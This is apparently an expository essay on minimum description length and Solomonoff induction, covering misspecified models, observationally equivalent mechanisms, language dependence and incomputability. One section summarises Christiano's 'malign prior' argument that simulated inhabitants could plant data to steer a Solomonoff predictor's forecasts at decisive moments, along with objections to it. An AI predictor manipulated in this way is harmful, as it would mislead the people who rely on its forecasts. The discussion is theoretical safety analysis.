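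Drawing one hypothesis instead of using the mixture's own forecast is important because, if P is outside the class, the mixture's code length can be much shorter than that of the best hypothesis. An average of many bad hypotheses may describe the data better than any single one, so a short code for the mixture is no evidence that the hypotheses in it are good. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the learning rate by the mixture's code length usually gave a value close to 1, and so did not solve the problem.

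Grünwald and van Ommen tested Safe Bayes on linear regression, where the task is to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In their main experiment, the true sum used only four inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.1, but the hypotheses could use up to 50 or 100. Every hypothesis had noise of constant variance. In the data, about half of the examples had no noise, with every input and the output equal to zero. The other half had noise with twice the assumed variance, so the overall variance matched the assumed one.

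Even though the noiseless examples lay exactly on the correct line, standard Bayesian inference put most of its weight on hypotheses with far too many inputs and made poor, overconfident predictions. Over the first 100 examples, its average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with up to 100 inputs available than with up to 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a sign, though not proof, that it would never recover with unlimited inputs.

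Safe Bayes soon settled on four inputs. It needed about twice as many examples as in a comparison experiment with constant noise, which is reasonable because half of the examples carried almost no information. With constant noise, standard Bayesian inference worked very well and Safe Bayes was only slightly worse. In a related experiment with polynomials and 100 data points, Safe Bayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4.

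Other common model selection methods, including Akaike's criterion, the Bayesian information criterion and cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data. When Grünwald and van Ommen used cross-validation to choose the learning rate, it worked if they measured squared error but not if they measured code length.

They chose the data to cause problems, and say further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data. The failure persisted, on a smaller scale, when the easy examples were only close to zero. Grünwald had proved in 2012 that a version of Safe Bayes converges to the hypotheses closest to P. That theorem requires a limit on how much any two hypotheses can differ in the probability they give to an observation, and these regression hypotheses do not satisfy it. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020)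 compares several other ways to set the learning rate.

### Can the class of all programs be misspecified?

One way to avoid misspecification is to make the hypothesis class as large as possible. Poland and Hutter consider every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below with increasing accuracy. This class includes programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. They regard it as the largest class that one can process, even in the limit, under standard restrictions on computation.

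Such a class contains the true process P if some program can compute, to any precision, the probability of each possible next observation given the earlier ones. Nature doesn't have to be deterministic, since even a fair coin has computable probabilities.

The assumption does exclude processes with uncomputable constants. Hutter suggests that one could reject such constants on philosophical grounds, but the coin example shows that a few of them do little harm to short-term forecasts. Uncomputable detail would be more serious if the process kept introducing more of it. Suppose the probability of a 1 at each step is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the next digit of a fixed sequence that no program can compute or predict. Encoding the record with a fair-coin model then takes 0.28 bits per step more than encoding it with P, however long the record is.

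But if the hidden sequence came from fair coin tosses, the observations have the same distribution as fair coin tosses. An observer who can't see the hidden sequence could not predict them any better than coin tosses, or tell from the record that the assumption was false. Computability is therefore partly an assumption about nature and partly a choice about what to count as chance.

The class of all programs also contains every computable description of noise. In Grünwald and Langford's original construction, a program could check whether the 30 features right after the good rule's feature all agree. If they do, the example is almost certainly easy, and the program outputs their common value. Otherwise it uses the good rule. This program would mislabel about 12% of examples, and encoding its errors would take about 433 bits per 1,000 examples, fewer than the lucky rules need.

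The classes people use in practice are much smaller. Regression often assumes noise of constant size, and the classifiers in Grünwald and Langford's theorem have a single error rate. Neural networks are more flexible, and a standard formula converts their outputs into probabilities that vary from case to case. Grünwald and Langford expect these more flexible models to usually be misspecified too, but they did not extend their theorem to them. They point out that modelers often have no idea how the noise arises, so they cannot list all the ways it might depend on the inputs.

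Enlarging the class of hypotheses can avoid the problem. With decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, statisticians usually give each final group of cases its own error rate, and this makes the class large enough. Adding all mixtures of the existing hypotheses is less reliable. Bayesian inference then converges to the mixture with the smallest KL divergence from P, but Grünwald and Langford warn that this mixture may label new cases less accurately than the best single rule.

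## Can the shortest program predict well and still have the wrong mechanism?

A record can determine at most the distribution P, and different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. For example, the logistic map and a fair coin do so when an observer records only whether the map's state is above one half. Two-part MDL may therefore select a program that makes perfect forecasts but has a mechanism very different from the real one. The wrong mechanism does not matter to someone who only observes the system, but it can mislead someone who wants to change part of the system or act on it in a new way.

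### Different machines with the same output

A hidden Markov model has a set of internal states. At each step it emits a symbol and then stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The observer sees the symbols but not the states. Two such models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible sequence of symbols the same probability.

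A machine alternates between two stages, A and B. At each step in stage A, it emits a 1 and then has a 1/2 chance of moving to stage B. At each step in stage B, it has a 1/10 chance of emitting a 0 and returning to stage A. Otherwise it emits a 1 and stays in stage B. It spends an average of 2 steps in A and 10 in B, so the average time from one 0 to the next is 12 steps.

If we swap the two probabilities, stage A becomes the slow one, but the sum of the two times has the same distribution. The original and swapped machines are therefore observationally equivalent if both start in stage A. Their programs differ only in the order of two numbers, so description length gives little or no reason to prefer either.

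Suppose an engineer speeds up stage A so that it always takes a single step. If A was the fast stage, the average time between 0s falls from 12 steps to 11. If A was the slow stage, the average falls to 3. Even an observer with an endless record of the original machine could not tell which to expect.

The machine does not need stages. After each 0, it could draw the waiting time at random from the same distribution and then count down. Its internal state would then determine when the next 0 was due, whereas nothing inside the two-stage machine settles this in advance. Two-part MDL can identify P in all these cases, because identification requires only the right distribution.

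### Generating takes less memory than predicting

Let both stages now end with probability 1/2, and suppose that n 1s have appeared since the last 0. The machine may still be in stage A, or it may have moved to stage B after any one of those n steps. Each of these n + 1 histories has the same probability, 2^(-n), so the machine is in stage B with probability n/(n + 1). The next symbol is a 0 with half that probability,

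n / (2(n + 1)).

The values are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, which approach 1/2 and never repeat. An optimal predictor therefore needs a separate state for every possible count of 1s. That requires infinitely many states, even though the machine that generates the symbols has only two.

James Crutchfield, a founder of computational mechanics, described a two-state machine of this kind in the 1990s. Computational mechanics studies how much memory a process requires. The smallest optimal predictor of a process assigns two pasts to the same state exactly when they lead to the same forecasts for the whole future. Wolfgang Löhr and Nihat Ay pointed out in 2009 that this predictor is not always the smallest hidden Markov model that generates the process. In the example, the predictor's state has an entropy of about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the generator's.

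However, the number of states is not the same as description length. A short program can forecast optimally by keeping two numbers, the current probabilities of stages A and B, and updating them after each symbol. Another short program can count the 1s and apply the formula above without representing the stages. Both programs compute the same distribution, and two-part MDL selects the shorter one. That may well be the counting program, from which nobody could learn that the machine has two stages.

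### Actions that nobody has tried

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them, because our decisions depend on what we expect to happen. The engineer's decision does depend only on a prediction, but that prediction is about a machine that has not run yet. Good forecasts for the existing machine do not provide that prediction.

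The same problem arises for an agent that chooses its own actions. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. The left button gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the false hypothesis that both buttons give a reward with probability 0.6 is 20 bits shorter than the true one. If the agent always presses the left button, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so two-part MDL keeps the shorter, false one forever.

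Hutter's guarantee for fixed policies holds here because the selected hypothesis predicts the left button correctly. But an agent that acts on its estimates has no reason to switch buttons, so it may lose an average of 0.3 rewards per step without ever finding out. Hutter warns about this failure to explore.

Exploring would settle the question fairly quickly. Each press of the right button gives an average of 0.33 bits of evidence for the true model, so about 61 presses cancel the 20-bit advantage. An agent that pressed it once in a hundred steps would need about 6,100 steps. But some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Hutter's example of an irreversible event is a second of inattention in a car.

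Changed conditions cause the same difficulty even when nobody is choosing actions. Two-part MDL's forecasts of the entire future approach those of P, but only if P generates that future. Once the engineer has altered stage A, a different process generates the symbols.

### Finding the observer in the world

So far the program has had to produce only the observer's data. Suppose instead that it simulates a whole world. The observer sees a tiny part of that world, so the program must also specify where in it to read the data.

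Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, counts this cost explicitly. He splits the description into a program q, which generates a world, and a program s, which extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, he selects the one that minimises

Length(q) + Length(s).

If a theory gives only probabilities, he adds the usual cost of encoding the data.

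Without the second term, the shortest theories would be useless. Consider a program that writes out the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 ...

The program is very short, and the string it produces contains every finite record somewhere, including a complete record of our universe. To forecast with it, we would have to know our position in the string. Stating where a typical 10,000-bit record occurs takes about 10,000 bits, so the theory with the shortest q has one of the longest total lengths once the position is included.

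A less extreme case is a program that runs all possible programs side by side, and so generates every computable world. To locate ourselves in this collection, we must state which program generates our world, and that takes as many bits as a conventional theory. The total is longer than the conventional theory by a constant, the length of the instructions for running everything. The two theories make the same forecasts, so we can prefer the conventional theory for being shorter, but no observation can increase the margin.

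In ordinary astronomy, locating the observer takes few bits compared with describing the physics. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed. If we number them by date of creation, picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, which is still 16,000 bits. Reading off what a person sees takes more bits than finding the person, since s must also describe the sensors, but physics with a huge universe and an unremarkable observer plausibly still has a short total description.

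The move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model of the planets involved the same trade-off. Astronomers observe from the Earth, so a Sun-centred model needs an extra routine to convert its positions into what they see. If both models were perfectly accurate, the Sun-centred one would be preferable only if it were simpler by more than the length of that routine. When a model gets some observations wrong, Hutter adds to its length the bits needed to correct them, and concludes that this makes the Sun-centred model clearly superior.

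This way of counting also favours worlds in which the data are easy to find. If two worlds have equally short programs but one contains a million times as many places where the observer could be, specifying the observer's place in that world takes about 20 more bits. The shortest pair could therefore have the wrong q if there were a short enough way to read the right data off a false world.

### Worlds with inhabitants

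In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that such false worlds might have inhabitants who deliberately arrange this. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, developed the argument with further examples. The argument concerns Solomonoff's mixture. Description length ignores running time, so a short program may run a world with simple physics for as long as it takes a civilisation to appear.

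The inhabitants might work out that some predictors in other worlds use the mixture to make important decisions. They could simulate one of these predictors and its surroundings, then write the data it has seen so far at an easily specified place in their own world, followed by a continuation they choose. A program that runs their world and reads from that place fits the predictor's data perfectly, so it contributes to the forecast.

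The program's share depends on its length. Suppose that, given the right physics, it takes 200 bits to locate the predictor's data among all the places in our world where one could read data. The inhabitants care only about data that affect important decisions. If there are 2^50 places with such data and the inhabitants divide their efforts equally among them, specifying one takes only 50 bits. They also have to choose which physics to simulate, but if they favour simple physics as the mixture does, this takes about as many bits as stating the physics directly. Their program is then the shorter one if describing their world and the place where they write takes fewer than 150 bits. Nobody knows whether it does, and these numbers are only illustrative. But the mixture adds up the shares of all such worlds, so no single world's program has to be that short.

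This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which limit the mixture's total error but not the timing of the errors. In Christiano's argument, the inhabitants time an error for when it matters most.

One reply is that different civilisations would want different outcomes, and some might prefer the true continuation, so their combined effect is unclear. Another is that the inhabitants would have to predict a mixture that no program can compute. If they use an approximation, the worlds inside it can contain only coarser approximations, and so on, and nobody has shown where this leads. A commenter on a later post about the argument expects it to break down when somebody tries to formalise it. The commenter adds that any real robot would have to approximate Solomonoff's method, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

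Wyeth (2025), by contrast, came to take the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, because the mixture assigns no special weight to the possibility that a computer inside the world is calculating the forecasts, although anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of that universe. Wyeth thinks this oversight could allow manipulation, but he still has many reservations. The problem may also not be specific to short programs. A post by David Matolcsi in LessWrong's collection *Malign Prior Arguments* treats Christiano's argument as a special case of a simpler one, which is that anybody who thinks they might be living in a simulation has to allow for the possibility that whoever runs it will interfere.

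The mechanism can be false even without inhabitants planning it. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, can carry out any computation, so in principle it can simulate our physics. If the shortest program for our data ran the Game of Life and read the data from a simulation inside it, it could always predict correctly. Someone who examined the program would wrongly conclude that the world is a grid of cells, and no observation would reveal the error.

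### A network that predicts orbits

We can't find the shortest program for our observations and examine its mechanism, but we can train a predictor on simulated data and test what it has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

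They then tested whether the network tended to generalise in a Newtonian way. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move relative to each other from then on. The researchers made 100 small artificial datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of these quantities, and trained the network a little further on each. A learner that relied on these quantities should give similar answers for orbits in which the quantities are similar. The network often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for orbits in which the quantities were very different.

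In another test, they trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for equations to find a formula that matched its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

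This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the recorded positions contain little information about it. That could account for some of the network's errors, but it does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

Vafa and colleagues took networks that predict moves in the board game Othello and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. A network can apparently predict legal moves without distinguishing between positions that allow the same next moves, even though those positions may allow different moves later in the game.

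*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to handle their own small errors. They used a simpler set of orbits, each with one planet and a fixed sun.

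These networks computed different things internally depending on how many past positions they could use. To measure what a network computed, Liu and colleagues checked how well a weighted sum of its internal values reproduced a given physical quantity.

| Past positions available | R² for the gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

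Newton's approach needs only two positions to calculate the force and, from it, the next position. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it, as Kepler did. The networks given more past positions also forecast better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. They could read a quantity from the network, but that does not prove that the network uses it to make its forecasts.

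Neither experiment tests the shortest program. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues has 109 million parameters, and it was trained to forecast accurately, with no penalty for description length. A program that applies Newton's law step by step takes a few lines, but a search for the shortest program that fits the data might not find it. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets, so each simulated planet follows an ellipse around its sun, and a short program based on Kepler's ellipses would predict the orbits just as well. The Kepler program would fail if a passing star disturbed a planet, but the data contain no such event.

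## Does the choice of programming language matter, and why should shorter be truer?

All the description lengths so far refer to one fixed programming language, and a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the length of the shortest program is suitable for quantifying Occam's razor, and its only disadvantage is that no algorithm can compute it. Its dependence on the language looks like a second disadvantage. The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between two languages.

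### Translating between languages

Let A and B be two universal languages. Because A is universal, we can write an interpreter for B in it. Let c be the length of the shortest such interpreter. Then for every hypothesis Q,

K_A(Q) ≤ K_B(Q) + c.

To prove this, take the shortest program for Q in B and put the interpreter in front of it. This gives a program in A that computes Q and has length K_B(Q) + c, so the shortest program for Q in A cannot be longer than that. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for A written in B. Therefore, for any Q, the two lengths differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

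Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this depends on choosing the languages first. If we fix two languages and then let a record grow, the difference between the lengths of its shortest descriptions in each becomes negligible per observation. But if the record comes first, somebody can choose a language that makes its description almost any length. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and builds a machine that prints the resulting string when its program is 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is universal, yet its shortest program for those million random bits is one bit long.

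A less extreme language can still change which hypothesis we select. Suppose B is the same as A except for one abbreviation: an initial 0 stands for a 500-bit routine, and an initial 1 means that an ordinary A program follows. An interpreter for B has to contain the routine, so it takes a little over 500 bits. Suppose also that the true process P takes 1,000 bits in A, and a rival that begins with the routine takes 1,200. In B, P takes 1,001 bits and the rival takes 701, so P goes from 200 bits shorter than the rival to 300 bits longer. This 500-bit shift is enough to reverse any smaller lead, whether the lead came from the descriptions or from the data. If the interpreters in both directions take 500 bits, the shift can reach 1,000, because one hypothesis may get longer while the other gets shorter.

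More data can offset the shift, but the time this takes depends on how quickly P gains on the rival.

| Rival to the true process | Bits P gains per step | Steps needed to offset 500 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator that disagrees on half the steps, 10% noise | 1.27 | 394 |
| A simulator that disagrees on 1 step in 100, 10% noise | 0.025 | 19,700 |
| A simulator that disagrees on 1 step in 100, 40% noise | 0.0012 | 427,000 |
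| A model without a mechanism that decides a two-way choice once in a million steps | 0.000001 | 500 million |

Changing the programming language can change which of two programs is shorter. If both programs compute the same distribution, no amount of data can offset that change, because the data fit both equally well. For example, an observer who records only whether the logistic map's value is above one half would normally select a fair coin as the model. In a language with a very short command for the map, the shortest program could be the map instead.

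The language also affects the guarantees. If the 1,000-bit simulator takes 1,500 bits in another language, the limit on the weighted vote's errors on noise-free data rises from 1,000 to 1,500. For a rule with these lengths, the number of independent examples that suffice for 1% error with 99% confidence rises from 69,776 to 104,433. The limit on errors for elimination grows by a factor of 2^500.

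### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in 1955. He defined "grue" to apply to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler, but only because our language has a basic word for green and not for grue.

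*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to programs. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones also needs a counter. After ten zeros, a preference for the shorter program therefore favours another zero. A different machine could run Python but flip every bit it prints after the tenth. On that machine, the two-line loop prints ten zeros and then ones, and a program needs the counter to print zeros forever, so the same preference favours a one after ten zeros.

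If the next bit is a zero, this observer drops the mistaken hypothesis after one error. But another machine could start flipping at the billionth bit, and its user would expect a change there after almost a billion zeros. The invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between any two of these machines, but it does not single out one machine as correct.

### Looking for a natural language

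Müller tried to find a mathematical reason to prefer ordinary machines. He thought unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. An ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the machine that stores it, but that machine can imitate an ordinary one if we put a 1 in front of each program.

To turn this into a measure, Müller used a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads the first bit of its program, it treats the rest as some machine, possibly a different one, would treat a new program. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine. If both do, the walk follows each with probability 1/2. Natural machines should be the ones the walk visits often. If the long-run share of visits to each machine settled to a fixed positive value, and the shares added up to 1, they could serve as weights for averaging over all machines. The average would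 give each string a probability that did not depend on any one machine.

Müller proved that no such set of weights exists for all universal machines. He constructed an infinite series of machines, M1, M2 and so on. Machine Mi reads i bits. It turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and into the next machine in the series otherwise. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2, 1/8 at M3 and so on. These chances shrink so quickly that a machine that starts as M1 has a 29% chance of never leaving. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

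The weights do exist for some smaller collections of machines, such as a collection of machines that reset to a chosen reference machine whenever a chosen string appears in their input. But the weights then depend on the string and the reference machine, so an arbitrary choice remains.

A further proof shows why restricting the collection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we relabel the outputs of every machine in a collection by the same computable one-to-one rule. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so they have the same weights, and we have no more reason to call one collection natural than the other. Müller's example is a description of a gas, in which one person may list the particles' positions before their velocities and another may do the reverse. Flipping every bit after the tenth is also such a relabelling, so a measure based on imitation cannot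 favour green over grue.

Müller concludes that no method can remove the dependence on a machine, because every method faces this ambiguity. He proved this for his own method but argued only informally that it extends to others. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good reasons to regard one machine as the most natural, but they would have to come from outside the theory.

### Would any other order work as well?

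Even if everybody agreed on a language, a more basic objection would remain, because the proofs that short programs eventually succeed do not use the fact that they are short. An observer who eliminates hypotheses in any fixed order eventually reaches the true one. The proofs for two-part MDL and the Bayes mixture need weights with a finite sum, but it does not matter why a particular hypothesis has a large weight.

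In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) show why it helps to rank theories in some order, and how little this has to do with simplicity. In one of their examples, Sally and Lisa record whether a bus runs in successive 12-hour periods and see 010101. Sally concludes that it runs in every second period. Lisa chooses another theory that fits, that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128, and predicts 100000 next. If Lisa has no preference among theories that fit, she can find one for any prediction.

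Gilboa and Samuelson's general model has a countable set of deterministic theories that includes the truth, and for every possible finite record, at least one theory in the set fits. An agent who considers only fit, and is equally likely to pick a theory that predicts a 0 or a 1, predicts correctly half the time forever. An agent who always uses the simplest theory that fits eventually predicts correctly every time. But the "simplicity order" in their proof can be any ranking in which only finitely many theories are at least as simple as any given one. Gilboa and Samuelson accept that the ranking could come from aesthetics, social norms or a Bayesian prior. Their result therefore supports having some preference among theories before seeing the data, but not specifically a preference for theories that are simple in the ordinary sense.

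Keeping a theory until it fails isn't enough. Suppose the truth is a sequence of zeros, and the agent always picks a theory that predicts a single 1 at some future step. If the 1 comes at the next step with probability 1/2, at the one after that with probability 1/4, and so on, each theory makes one correct prediction on average before it fails. The agent is again right only half the time, because it never picks the true theory. A fixed ranking ensures that it eventually does. Random choice also works if every theory has a fixed positive weight and the agent picks each theory that still fits with probability proportional to its weight.

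With noisy data, a preference for simplicity can be harmful if the agent uses the simplest theory whose fit is above some threshold. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a group of simple theories that each predict correctly except when the agent is about to use them. Each theory has a good record because the agent uses it only occasionally, but with 10% noise the agent's predictions are right only 10% of the time. They fix this by requiring a theory to have fitted well throughout most of the record. Two-part MDL avoids the problem because each theory needs more bits than the true process to encode the data whenever the agent uses it, so its total code length eventually becomes longer than that of the true process.

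### Testing the objection on the Occam bound

The bound by Blumer and colleagues for independent examples seems to connect simplicity with truth more directly, since a short rule that fits a large sample probably has a low error. But the sample size it requires depends on the code used to measure length. Suppose a true rule takes 100 bits in one code and 1,000 in a scrambled one. For 1% error with 99% confidence, 7,392 examples suffice with the first code and 69,776 with the second, and both guarantees are valid. For another rule that takes 1,000 bits in the first code and 100 in the scrambled one, the sample sizes are reversed.

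The proof relies only on there being few short rules. At most 2^100 rules have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer. We could pick another 2^100 rules at random before seeing the data, give them the short codewords, and be just as well protected against a rule fitting the data by chance. The objection therefore applies to this bound too.

No code can give every rule a short description. Among 2^1000 different rules, the share with descriptions of 100 bits or fewer is at most 2^(-900). Any code therefore favors a tiny minority of rules, and the bound does not show whether the true rule is one of them. If it isn't, the learner may find no short rule that fits, but will not be misled into trusting a bad one.

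Program length has one advantage over an arbitrary order. A program in a universal language can include a decoder for any other code that a program can decode. If a specialist's code describes the true process in 50 bits, and the decoder takes 300 bits to write, then a program of about 350 bits describes the process too. The shortest program is therefore longer than the specialist's description by at most the length of the decoder. This is a reason to use a universal language when we don't know which code is suitable, but the decoder may be very long.

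### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has defended Occam's razor without claiming that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He argues that preferring them minimizes the number of times an inquirer may have to change their mind, in the worst case, before settling on the truth.

We can apply the argument to the hypotheses "all ones" and, for every n, "n ones, then zeros". An observer who starts with "all ones" changes their mind at most once, when the first 0 arrives. Suppose another observer starts with "a million ones, then zeros", and the ones continue past the millionth step. This observer must eventually switch to "all ones", because otherwise they would never find the truth if the sequence is all ones. A 0 can still arrive after that and force a second change.

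The first observer's strategy is better in the worst case whatever language we use, even one in which "a million ones, then zeros" has the shortest program. Kelly's argument therefore gives a reason to prefer one order of hypotheses over another, which the convergence theorems don't. But simplicity in this argument depends on which switches between hypotheses the data can force, not on program length. "All ones" comes first because the data could force a switch from it to any of the other hypotheses, but could never force a switch back once a 0 has appeared.

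The argument gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis when this asymmetry is missing. If "all ones" and "a million ones, then zeros" are the only two hypotheses, the observation after the millionth shows which is true, so an observer who starts with either one changes their mind at most once. The choice between green and grue has the same form.Lowering the number of changes also doesn't limit how long the observer stays wrong.

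### What makes Solomonoff's mixture reliable?

Solomonoff's mixture gives more weight to shorter programs, and its forecasts converge to those of any true process that a program can compute. Sterkenburg concludes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that this convergence does not justify Occam's razor. In his view, the mixture's central assumption is that the data come from a computable process, and the preference for simplicity does not help explain why the mixture works.

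Sterkenburg similarly argues in his 2026 chapter that the mixture is reliable because it gives every computable process a positive weight. If P has weight w, encoding a record with the mixture takes at most -log2 w more bits than encoding it with P. A weight of 2^(-1000) limits the excess to 1,000 bits, whether P has that weight because its program is 1,000 bits long or for some other reason.

We can also get the same family of mixtures without weighting programs by length. In Solomonoff's definition, the machine reads fair coin tosses, so every ten-bit program has a probability of 1/1,024. If each input bit is instead a 1 with probability 3/4, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 5.6%, and one of ten 0s about one in a million. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that both kinds of input generate exactly the same family of predictors as we vary the universal machine. Whether such a predictor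 favours short programs therefore depends partly on how we write it down.

The weights still matter. A larger weight for P lowers the limit on the excess, so a preference for short programs helps if P is short. Sterkenburg objects to treating the convergence theorem as evidence that P is short.

### Has Solomonoff solved induction?

Li and Vitányi's textbook suggests that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from the observed to the unobserved. Sterkenburg considers defending this claim without assuming that nature is computable. Hans Reichenbach argued that although nobody can guarantee that induction will succeed, it might succeed whenever any method does. The bound of -log2 w bits seems to achieve this, because it holds on every sequence and for every predictor in the mixture, even if none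 of them is the true process.

The mixture of all computable predictors is not itself computable. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, a program can compute its forecast at each step and then output a symbol to which the method gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. Sterkenburg concludes that no usable prediction method is universal, and that each must assume that some patterns will not occur.

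Advocates reply that the mixture is still an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that this gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. He thinks that without a reason to prefer a particular machine, the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

Neth argues that two defenses of Solomonoff induction undermine each other. The first is that the choice of language doesn't matter in the long run, because all Solomonoff mixtures eventually agree. By the invariance theorem, each mixture gives positive probability to everything the others do, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem their forecasts merge with probability one. The second is that, although the mixtures are not computable, we can use computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, every computable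 approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then no longer guarantees that their forecasts will merge.

The approximations may even move apart as the data accumulate. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one observer gives positive probability to something another considers impossible, the first must also give positive probability to the two reaching maximal disagreement after seeing the same data. For example, one observer may be certain that a sequence is all zeros while the other treats it as tosses of a fair coin. After a million zeros, they still disagree about the next bit, and the first gives probability 1 to the zeros never ending while the second gives it probability 0. We could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that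 would assume something about the world beyond computability, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

The dilemma removes a general guarantee, but sensible approximations may still agree in practice. If two computable mixtures both give the true process a positive weight, their forecasts both converge to those of the true process, and so to each other.

Neth also notes that agreement in the long run does not determine what we should expect after a finite number of green emeralds. The theorems show that if the true process is short in a language chosen before seeing the data, and their other conditions hold, an observer can learn to predict well from a correspondingly small amount of data. They do not show that the process is short in that language. The argument that we should trust our usual languages because they have described the world briefly so far is itself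 inductive. A language that differs from ours only in how it describes future observations would have had the same success.

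## What changes when the shortest program cannot be found?

Exact-fit selection and two-part MDL both minimise a length that no algorithm can compute. In practice, an observer has to use the shortest program found so far. That program may be much longer than the shortest one that exists, and it may have a different mechanism.

### Why no algorithm can find it

Let K(x) again be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts. No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could put it inside another program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one for which K(x) is more than a million. Such a string must exist, because there are more strings than programs of a million bits or fewer. But the program that prints it contains only the 10,000 bits, a short loop and the number one million, so it is far shorter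 than a million bits, which contradicts K(x) being more than a million. The same argument rules out longer programs if we replace a million with a large enough number.

The argument also limits a less ambitious method, one that never makes a mistake but can confirm for only some strings that they have no program shorter than a given length. If a 10,000-bit method of this kind could confirm that a string has no program shorter than a million bits, adding a short loop would produce a program of little more than 10,000 bits that finds such a string and prints it. That is a contradiction, so the method can't confirm any minimum length much above 10,000 bits.

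An upper bound on K(x) is easy to find, since the length of any program that prints x is one. To lower the bound, we can run all programs side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn, and keep the shortest one that has printed x and halted. Its length reaches K(x) after a finite time, but we may not know when it has. Shorter programs may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* defines a computable substitute for K by limiting running time and memory. Its value falls towards K as those limits rise.

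Some guarantees don't need the shortest program. Langford's error bound for independent examples holds for every rule that fits them, so a learner who stops searching early still gets a valid but weaker bound. The theorems on identification and convergence, by contrast, are about the shortest program itself.

### When a shorter code comes with a worse model

Adriaans and Vitányi (2009), in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, studied how the model changes while the search is running. Their procedure runs all programs up to a given length in parallel and replaces the current model only when another gives a shorter two-part code. There are finitely many such programs, and none can return once replaced, so the replacements eventually stop. The final model fits the data almost as well as any model within the length limit, but no test can show that the search has reached it.

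Before that point, a shorter code can come with a worse fit. Adriaans and Vitányi compare this to a jigsaw puzzle, where sorting the pieces by shape creates order that the solver then has to undo to solve the puzzle.

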